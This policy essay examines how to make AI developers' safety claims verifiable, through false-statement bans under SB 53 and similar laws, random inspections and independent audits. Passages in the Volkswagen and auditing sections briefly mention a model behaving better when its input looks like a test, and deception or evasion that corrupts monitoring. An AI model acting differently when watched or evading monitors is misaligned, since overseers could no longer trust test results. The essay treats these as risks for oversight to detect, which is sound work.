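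A cleaner test came in the summer of 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered officers of nearly a thousand of the largest listed companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Two studies examined how share prices reacted, which is an indirect measure of honesty. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 banking groups and found that their shares rose when they certified, which suggests that investors learned something. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no such reaction across a broader set of companies.

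The idea that signing makes people more honest has lost support. A well-known 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that people cheated less when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, the same team and two colleagues failed to reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in its field experiment.

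The better argument for certification is that it gives a prosecutor a named person, a dated statement and a list of what that person claims to have done. That can raise p and the personal penalty for lying, even if signing has no effect on anyone's conscience.

### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 bans certain false or misleading statements instead of requiring a certificate or a named signer. Its risk clause bars every developer above the law's computing threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. Its compliance clause bars large developers from making such a statement about implementing or complying with their own safety frameworks.

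The risk clause covers any kind of statement, whether in an interview, a blog post or a formal report. But the statement must be about catastrophic risk, so the clause doesn't cover false claims about dangers below the law's threshold. The compliance clause has no such threshold, so it fills part of the gap. For example, it applies if a large developer falsely announces that it ran a test its framework promised for a lesser danger.

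SB 53's ban on lying about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but its section on fines mentions only large ones. A smaller developer that lies therefore breaks the law without facing a fine under SB 53.

Neither clause requires proof that the developer knew its statement was false. SB 53 instead has a good-faith exception, which excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The developer needs both:

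| What the developer believed | Was the belief reasonable? | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false | Irrelevant | No |
| The statement was true | No, because it ignored a failed test | No |
| The statement was true | Yes, though later tests proved it wrong | Yes |

The middle row matters because it covers developers who are honest but too optimistic, whom a rule against knowing lies would miss. The last row protects careful developers, which keeps q, the chance of penalising an honest report, low.

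The scope of the exception will depend on what courts count as reasonable. AI testing has few settled standards, so a developer will probably point to what its competitors do, and if they all run the same weak test, relying on it may look reasonable. The text also leaves open who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, which matters a great deal when nearly all the evidence is inside the company. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from its published documents. The law contains no general duty to keep the logs and messages that would show what the developer knew.

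A ban on false statements can also encourage silence, since a company that never mentions catastrophic risk cannot misdescribe it. SB 53 limits this by making large developers publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. But it sets no particular standards for these disclosures (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), so a developer can comply by stating a threshold too vague to contradict.

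According to the same committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The exception is defensible for the reasons above. The cut matters little in the earlier example, where a false report was worth $200 million, because neither fine comes close to removing that gain. Linking the fine to the company's revenue would have made much more difference than keeping the higher cap.

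Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. That protects developers from speculative suits, but a provable falsehood goes unpunished if that office lacks the time, expertise or will to pursue it. As of early December 2026, no penalty under the ban appears to be on the public record. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation in February that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which OpenAI denied. The caption of the state's November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than SB 53.

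### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York copied California's ban almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same two clauses and the same exception. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, contains both clauses, and Greenberg Traurig's summary of the signed law lists both clauses and the exception.

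Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission can impose the same fine for breaches of the Act's substantive duties, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks.

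| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 | Power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026 |
| False statements covered | Any statement on catastrophic risk or on following the framework | Same | Same | Answers to the Commission's requests |
| Excuse for error | Good faith and reasonable | Same | Same | Neither intentional nor negligent |
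| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

Only the European fine increases with the company's turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3 percent fine is $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed a $200 million gain once p passed about 13 percent. Under New York's law, the state would have to prove 68 falsehoods to cancel the same gain, even if every falsehood were detected. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under Article 101 yet, and the New York and Illinois bans have not taken effect.

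The two newer state laws contain some useful drafting. New York's law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the office could prescribe what a threshold claim must contain without waiting for another statute. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and false information there can cost $1,000 for each day it stays uncorrected. A daily penalty gives the filer a reason to correct an error quickly, and a much larger one would suit safety claims.

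Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would make it easier to compare one release with the next. Its law also comes closest to requiring a signed certificate. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), large developers will need a yearly audit from 2028, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The signer is therefore an outsider, and no officer of the developer has to certify the underlying claims.

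### Changes to the standard

A precise claim is of little use if the developer can change the standard behind it without telling anyone. Accounting rules let outsiders follow this kind of change. A listed company that switches accounting methods generally has to recalculate earlier years' results under the new method, so that readers can compare results across years.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a large developer change its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 5 March, and publish the new framework on 30 March. The justification must explain why the framework changed but does not have to list the changes.

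*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn about such changes from developers' own explanations. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 files in all, and whatever each developer published about its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The study counted any statement in which a developer undertakes a practice as a commitment, at any strength from "must" to "may".

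A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but renumbering a paragraph did not. Zhu then classified changes by what a reader would learn from the developer's explanation alone. A change was announced if the explanation made clear that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the explanation named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent.

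The strict measure treats partial announcements as unannounced, and the lenient measure does not. Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 had 27 material changes, of which 14 were announced, 10 partially announced and 3 silent. Its rate of unannounced changes is therefore 13 out of 27 (48 percent) on the strict measure and 3 out of 27 (11 percent) on the lenient one.

That was the lowest strict rate in the study. Across the eight traced revisions that came with an explanation, 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent) went unannounced on the strict measure and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient one. xAI made the other four traced revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

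About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 percent and 30 percent. So developers generally mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear.

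Some of the silent changes were important. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.0 replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version of its policy kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the difference.

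These figures have serious weaknesses. Language models did the first coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Two further models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a change was announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scale's inventor sets a minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of that disagreement was over the line between announced and partially announced, so the 64 percent figure is less secure than the 30 percent one. When Zhu counted by section of the framework instead of by single commitment, the strict rate fell to 49 percent. The study also has no comparison with other industries, and it cannot show that anybody concealed a change on purpose.

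The most important finding for a drafter, whatever the exact rate, comes from an Anthropic revision that Zhu traced in detail. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, showed all five of the revision's material changes. The two prose explanations published with it did not announce two of the five, by the strict measure. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which had 86 material changes.

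Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify changes, but it does not seem to have produced such lists. On the strict measure, developers' explanations left 60 percent of changes unannounced for revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for those completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. The EU's code of practice asks for a changelog stating how and why a framework changed, but a developer can satisfy this with general descriptions.

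A legislature could also borrow the accounting rule and require a developer that changes a threshold to judge its next model under both the old and new versions. If the model passed only under the new one, the public would know that it passed because of the change.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Google DeepMind's framework supplies a good example of a threshold losing its precision. An earlier version referred to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI research and development. Its successor refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", as Zhu notes, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Suppose an invented developer with the looser threshold publishes this claim:

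> Our evaluations indicate that Model M does not substantially accelerate AI research compared with historical rates.

It would be very hard to prove this false. The developer can choose the historical period after seeing the results, and "substantially" could mean 20 percent or 500 percent. "Indicate" leaves room for a contrary test in a drawer. Even the older wording offered twice the speed only as an example and left open how to measure it. A version that somebody could disprove might read:

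> Model M, in the version released on 10 November 2026, is below the research-acceleration threshold in version 4 of our framework. A model crosses the threshold if our researchers complete the 20 tasks in Annex A at least twice as fast with it as with the tools we used in December 2024. We treat a model as having crossed if the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the speed-up reaches 2. In October we assigned 40 researchers at random to work with Model M or with the older tools. The speed-up was 1.4, with an interval of 1.2 to 1.7. Annex B lists every other test of research acceleration that we ran on this model, including unfinished ones. Before signing, our chief executive and head of evaluations asked each person who ran a test about contrary results, and neither knows of any that Annex B omits. We will publish a correction within five working days of learning that any part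 of this statement is wrong.

Each part now has a record or a witness that could contradict it:

| Part of the claim | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | File records showing that the developer changed the model after the test |
| The threshold is a twofold speed-up | A redline or an archived copy of version 4 with a different figure |
| The speed-up was 1.4 | The raw task times |
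| Annex B is complete | A log of an unlisted test, or an employee who ran one |
| The signers asked about contrary results | A tester whom nobody asked, or a message warning one of the signers |

Rewriting the claim does not show that a twofold speed-up is the right threshold, or that the 20 tasks represent AI research well. A developer could pick tasks that its model happens to do badly. Someone outside the company has to judge the choice of tasks, which is easier when they are listed in an annex.

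The precise claim may also turn out to be wrong even if nobody lied. If an outside team repeats the experiment with better prompting and finds a speed-up of 2.3, the model was over the threshold. A court would still have to ask whether the developer had been honest and reasonable in October, and it would look first at the last two rows of the table.

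## Deciding whom to inspect, how often and with how much warning

A precise claim raises the detection probability p only if somebody compares it with the records. An authority rarely has the staff to do that for every claim, so it has to choose which claims to check, how often, how thoroughly and with how much notice. Researchers have studied these choices in inspections of taxpayers, importers, employers and the local governments that run air monitors.

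### Selection by lot and by risk

An authority can select by risk, sending inspectors where it expects violations, or it can audit self-assessments at random, so that nobody can know they are exempt. Selecting by risk finds more violations per visit if the authority is right about where the risk lies. But anyone who works out the criteria can avoid meeting them, and an authority that selects only by risk won't visit them and learn that it misjudged the risk.

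American tax enforcement uses both methods. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, a chapter of the tax agency's yearly data book, the agency selects returns by random sampling and computerised screening, among other methods, and conducts most audits by mail or face to face. Its audit rates rise steeply with income. These are the rates for 2021, the latest tax year for which the usual time limit has passed:

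| Total positive income | Share of taxpayers audited |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025 and processed 271.4 million returns and other forms, or about 545 for every audit. The 271.4 million includes forms that nobody would audit.

Recent staffing cuts will probably push these rates down. The IRS lost about 27 percent of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025 and started about 30 percent fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The division that audits small businesses and the self-employed opened no new examinations from March 2025 to the end of September. Audits of taxpayers with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27 percent, according to the Journal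 of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

The IRS also uses computers to check returns against what employers, banks and others report. In fiscal 2025 it closed 987,460 cases from these checks and assessed an average of about $6,000 per case. Auditors recommended an average of about $54,000 in additional tax per audit.

A Danish experiment showed how much such third-party reports matter. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the rest unaudited. Auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported most income, overall evasion was only about 3 percent of tax owed.

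The Danish authority learned this because it also audited people who did not look suspicious. If it had audited only suspicious returns, it would have learned how often its suspicions were right, but not what it was missing in the other returns. The result also suggests spending inspectors' time on information that no third party reports, which for an AI developer is nearly everything in a claim about a safety threshold.

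Regulators can also use a lottery to choose whom to inspect within a high-risk group. The federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has a programme for workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large randomised trial of that programme.

### What inspections do to later behaviour

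The best-known evidence on random safety inspections is a 2012 study in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. It covered California firms in high-injury industries between 1996 and 2006, and compared 409 that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar firms that it had not inspected. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, reports that injuries fell by 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent after an inspection. Sales, payroll, employment and credit ratings did not detectably change.

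In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial. The Labor Department's reviewers were more cautious and rated the causal evidence "moderate". The state had chosen firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew them from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes it likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall.

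Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports an experiment in Norway on nearly 2,000 firms that imported manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys and electronics. The environmental agency wanted to know whether the firms followed the rules on hazardous substances. In a lottery that Telle helped to design, the agency divided the firms by type, size and potential harm, shuffled each group in a spreadsheet and worked down the list. Some firms had to audit themselves by filling in a form and posting it back, while officials visited others and filled in the same form.

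The agency carried out 420 self-audits and 114 visits over three years. It found at least one violation in 30 percent of the self-audits and 54 percent of the visits. Firms were assigned to one or the other at random, so the two groups should have been breaking the rules about equally often, and the self-audits seem to have missed more than two-fifths of the violating firms. Some of those firms may have misunderstood the rules, and the agency did not record how serious each violation was, but the comparison is still an unusually direct measure of the violations that self-assessment misses.

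An audit also improved behaviour the following year. The agency found violations at 26 percent of firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41 percent of firms it had not. A visit lowered the rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 12 for a self-audit.

Merely announcing more audits had no measurable effect. Before the first round, the agency sent randomly chosen firms a letter saying it would audit more importers and reminding them of the penalties. Inspectors later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that got the letter and 33 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Danish taxpayers did respond to letters stating a 50 or 100 percent chance of an audit, but Telle calls the effect surprisingly small.

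Telle attributes the Norwegian result to the agency's usual practice of warning firms first and punishing only those that ignored the warning. A firm that expects only a warning at first has little reason to comply before an inspector arrives but good reason to comply afterwards, which fits both findings. The experiment cannot rule out simpler explanations, such as managers not reading the letter. But if Telle is right, an authority that responds to a developer's first false claim with a warning loses most of the deterrence that inspections could provide.

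### Published schedules

The EPA requires American counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Many monitors run only one day in six because of the cost. The agency once estimated that such a site costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that runs daily. The EPA chose a fixed cycle over random dates to limit administrative costs, and it published the calendar before each year began.

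Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution when monitors were on and off. Around monitors that ran one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on the days they ran. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and where the authorities retired a one-in-six monitor, the gap disappeared.

The gaming was concentrated in periods when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit. The gap was then more than 7 percent, compared with almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. Cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a monitored day. Local governments bear some of the penalties when a county fails the standard, so they had their own motive to keep pollution down on those days.

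In September 2025 the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, confirmed that the problem persisted. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* found that at sites that monitored one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. About 36 percent of the intermittent sites had worse air on average on their off days, and 18 percent of those would have gone from passing the national standard to failing it if the off days had counted. The office stressed that its statistics did not show malice at any particular site.

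They advised the EPA to share the schedule only with the agencies and laboratories that run the monitors, and to screen for suspicious sites using other measurements. The EPA agreed. Restricting the schedule should make it harder for factories to time their pollution around the monitoring, but state and local agencies would still know the dates, and Zou's evidence on warnings points to local governments. Drawing the dates at random and revealing them as late as the equipment allows would address both problems.

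Assessors can also game a check by deliberately leaving gaps in the record. Even at sites where air monitors were meant to run every day, pollution was about 4 percent higher on days when the monitor was off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, devised a test for deliberate shutdowns. They treated a local government's own pollution alerts as a sign that it expected bad air, and checked whether monitors tended to stop recording around those days. An authority checking AI developers could similarly ask why a test log stops shortly before a launch decision.

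### Shallow audits

The richest American taxpayers look more honest than most in random audits. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) pooled 105,167 random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1 percent. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4 to 5 percent of their income, compared with less than 1 percent for people in the top 0.01 percent.

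Guyton and colleagues then looked at evasion discovered by means other than the random audits. Special enforcement drives between 2009 and 2012 had led many Americans to disclose hidden offshore assets, and very rich people were heavily over-represented among those who came forward. The random audits had almost never detected such assets, even when the audited taxpayer had them.

The audits of individuals also missed income from private businesses whose profits count as their owners' income, because auditors checked the owner's personal return but usually not whether the business had reported its income correctly. A smaller programme of random audits examined one type of these businesses, the S corporation, and found about 20 percent of net income unreported. That was five times the under-reporting that the audits of individuals had found in income from such private businesses.

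When Guyton and colleagues allowed for both kinds of evasion, the top 1 percent's share of all unreported income rose from 11 percent to between 20 and 44 percent. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. The increase itself is better established, because it rests on known cases that the auditors missed. They blame the audit procedures of the time and not random selection, which provides a representative sample of returns but doesn't ensure that auditors examine the right records.

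High audit rates can make this worse. Guyton and colleagues extended the standard model of evasion by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost to make their evasion harder to detect. The rich gain most from paying it because they evade larger sums and face more audits. An authority that inspects more without inspecting more deeply may therefore push the most capable evaders to hide their evasion better.

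An AI developer's equivalent of the personal return is the published test and its score. An inspector could recalculate the score correctly and still miss that the developer had abandoned a more worrying test, used weak prompting or released a different version of the model.

### A lottery over 40 claims

A tax authority can select at random from millions of returns, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If an authority drew one of five developers to inspect each year, the other four would know they wouldn't be inspected until the next draw. The authority therefore has to select at random among claims, model versions, test logs and dates rather than among developers.

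Suppose that five developers each make eight threshold claims a year, 40 in all, and that an authority can re-examine six in full. Each claim then has a 15 percent chance of selection. Multiplying that by the chance that a re-examination would expose a false claim gives p. The last column below uses the earlier example, in which releasing a model four weeks early was worth $200 million.

| Chance that a re-examination exposes a false claim | p | Smallest penalty that removes the gain |
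|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | $1.33 billion |
| 60% | 9% | $2.22 billion |
| 20% | 3% | $6.67 billion |

The more false claims a developer makes, the more likely it is to be caught. If re-examination always detects a false claim, a developer with two among the 40 has a 28 percent chance of being caught. With three the chance is 39 percent, and with five it is 58 percent.

If the authority has a fixed quota of six inspections and uses them up by August, however, every developer knows that the claims it files in the autumn won't be inspected. Promising each developer exactly one inspection a year would create the same problem. The authority can avoid this by drawing separately for each claim on the day it arrives, giving each one a 15 percent chance of inspection. The average is still six a year, but the number would fall between three and nine in about 88 percent of years. The authority needs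 enough slack in its staffing to handle nine.

The authority can also vary the odds of re-examination according to what a developer claims. Kaplow and Shavell's work on self-reporting implies checking clean reports most often. If 30 of the claims are that a model is below a threshold and ten are that it is above the threshold but has safeguards in place, the authority could give each claim in the first group an 18 percent chance of re-examination and each in the second a 6 percent chance, and still average six re-examinations. The second rate should not be zero, because a developer can admit that a model is dangerous and lie about the safeguards.

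The authority would do better to keep the lottery for its six full re-examinations, and use quick checks to confirm that all 40 claims came with complete records, than to replace the six with 30 quick ones. If a quick check exposed one false claim in five, p would be 75 percent × 20 percent, which is again 15 percent. But that figure assumes that liars do not adapt. A developer that knew what the quick check covered would put the falsehood somewhere else, as the owners of private businesses could, and p would fall towards zero for the claims that matter most.

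Once a claim is selected, inspectors can also choose at random which of its test logs to read. Suppose there are 400 logs and inspectors have time to read 40 closely. If the developer has altered 20 of the 400, the inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one altered log. If it has altered only the one that matters, their chance is 10 percent. Random selection works well against widespread falsification, but inspectors need targeted questions or an insider's tip to find a single altered log reliably.

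Inspections of safeguards need to fall on random dates, because a company's claim that it monitors a model for misuse can be true one day and false the next. If a developer switched its monitoring off on 30 days of the year, six visits on random dates would have about a 40 percent chance of hitting at least one of those days, while six visits on dates published in advance would probably miss them all.

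This lottery would be a poor measure of the industry's honesty. Even if all six re-examined claims held up, the result could not rule out, at the usual 5 percent level, that as many as 14 of the 40 were false. Random tax audits can measure evasion because there are tens of thousands of them. Re-examining six claims is meant to make every developer prepare each claim knowing that inspectors might check it.

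### What an unannounced check would require

It is unclear whether any authority can check an AI developer without warning today. California's SB 53 has no inspection programme, and the information it guarantees comes from the developers. When the European Commission formally requests information from a developer, it reveals what it wants to see.

To inspect claims picked by the lottery, an authority would first need the legal power to demand the records behind them without showing grounds for suspicion. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a workplace-safety inspector needs a warrant if the employer refuses entry, but can get one by showing that the business was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A documented lottery should qualify as such a plan.

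The penalty for refusing an inspection, or for deleting records once it begins, has to be at least as large as the penalty for making a false claim. If the penalty for a false claim were $1.33 billion and the fine for obstruction were $1 million, a guilty developer would obstruct the inspection.

The number of inspectors could be small, though they would need rare skills. If four specialists spent eight weeks on each re-examination, a busy year with nine re-examinations would take 288 working weeks, or between six and seven full-time people. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its enforcement staff in a year, which suggests that keeping inspectors may be harder than funding them at first. Norway charges the firms it audits for the work, which protects inspections from some budget cuts. An AI authority could charge every developer a yearly fee, so its income would not depend on whom it inspected.

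The authority would also need records that existed before the lottery picked the claim. Developers would have to keep their test logs and an unaltered copy of each model version they make a claim about. On the day of filing, the developer could send the authority a digital fingerprint of those files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. Inspectors could then give a week's notice before examining old tests, because they could detect any changes to the logs. A fingerprint can't reveal a log that the developer left out, so inspectors would still have to question the people who ran the tests. It also can't show whether safeguards are running now, so inspectors would have to check those without notice.

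## Choosing auditors and giving them enough access

A public authority that lacks specialists can require each developer to hire a third-party auditor to check and report on the developer's compliance. Companies have long had their accounts audited this way. The usual arrangement is weak because the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year.

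### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this weakness comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

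Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and moved a randomly chosen half to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
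- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but only 41 percent were within it when the colleges repeated the readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

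Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

These figures give a rough detection probability, p. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were over the limit and auditors reported about 16 percent as over it, so they revealed roughly 35 percent of the violations. Under the new system, they revealed roughly 86 percent. This assumes that auditors seldom reported a compliant reading as over the limit. If AI audits improved by as much, the smallest penalty that cancels a $200 million gain from a false safety-threshold claim would fall from about $570 million to about $230 million.

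Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain why honest audits mainly changed behaviour at the dirtiest plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

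Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, fixed fees and repeat readings together, so they could not measure the effect of each separately. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a guaranteed fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. An auditor who expects repeat readings still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants choose whom to hire. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

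### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

An honest auditor can still be fooled if the product works differently during a test. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

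In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with emissions-measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens that had passed laboratory emissions tests. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and issued a recall that did not fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after California's regulator kept testing and officials refused to approve the next year's models.

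Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring the cars in ordinary use. More careful laboratory work would not have exposed it, because the laboratory readings were accurate. An AI auditor likewise needs evidence about the model that customers use, since a developer could submit a version with stricter filters for testing. A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test, even if nobody at the company intended that.

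### Who pays, what the auditor sees and what it publishes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is a detailed proposal for outside experts with access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Some contributors work for organisations that could sell such audits or related services, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

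Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee must not depend on its findings, but they doubt this rule is enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or its access to the model. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence. A specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that level because so few companies build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the industry to move away from having developers pay their auditors directly, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

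Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors, because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. They suggest copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American financial auditors and can bar them from practising.

What the auditor sees determines which falsehoods it can find:

| Source | What it helps to check | What it can miss |
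|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer's claims agree with one another and with its framework | Anything the developer left out |
| Test logs | Whether staff ran the promised tests and got the reported scores | Unlogged tests, or tests that were too easy |
| The model | Whether outsiders can draw out a dangerous capability or break the safeguards | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
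| Staff interviews | Who knew of bad results and how managers decided to release | What staff do not know or will not say |

An auditor can also be wrong about a company even if it correctly judges everything it examines. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. The best-known product may be safe while an internal model is not. A developer may change a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit. A company may protect its public service well but guard its model's weights poorly. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief could use them to run the model.

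The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft, but the audit record would show any objections it raised and how the auditors answered them. If the developer withheld information without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst.

The designer also has to choose the standard auditors apply. An auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises will pass a developer that promised very little. But no generally accepted outside standard for AI is detailed enough to audit against yet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the developer's claims and also compare its practices with the law and industry best practice. I think that is right, though for the next few years the comparison with best practice will depend heavily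 on the auditor's own judgment.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates, which assumed heavy investment for the higher levels.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Feasible |
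|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model in full, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
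| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

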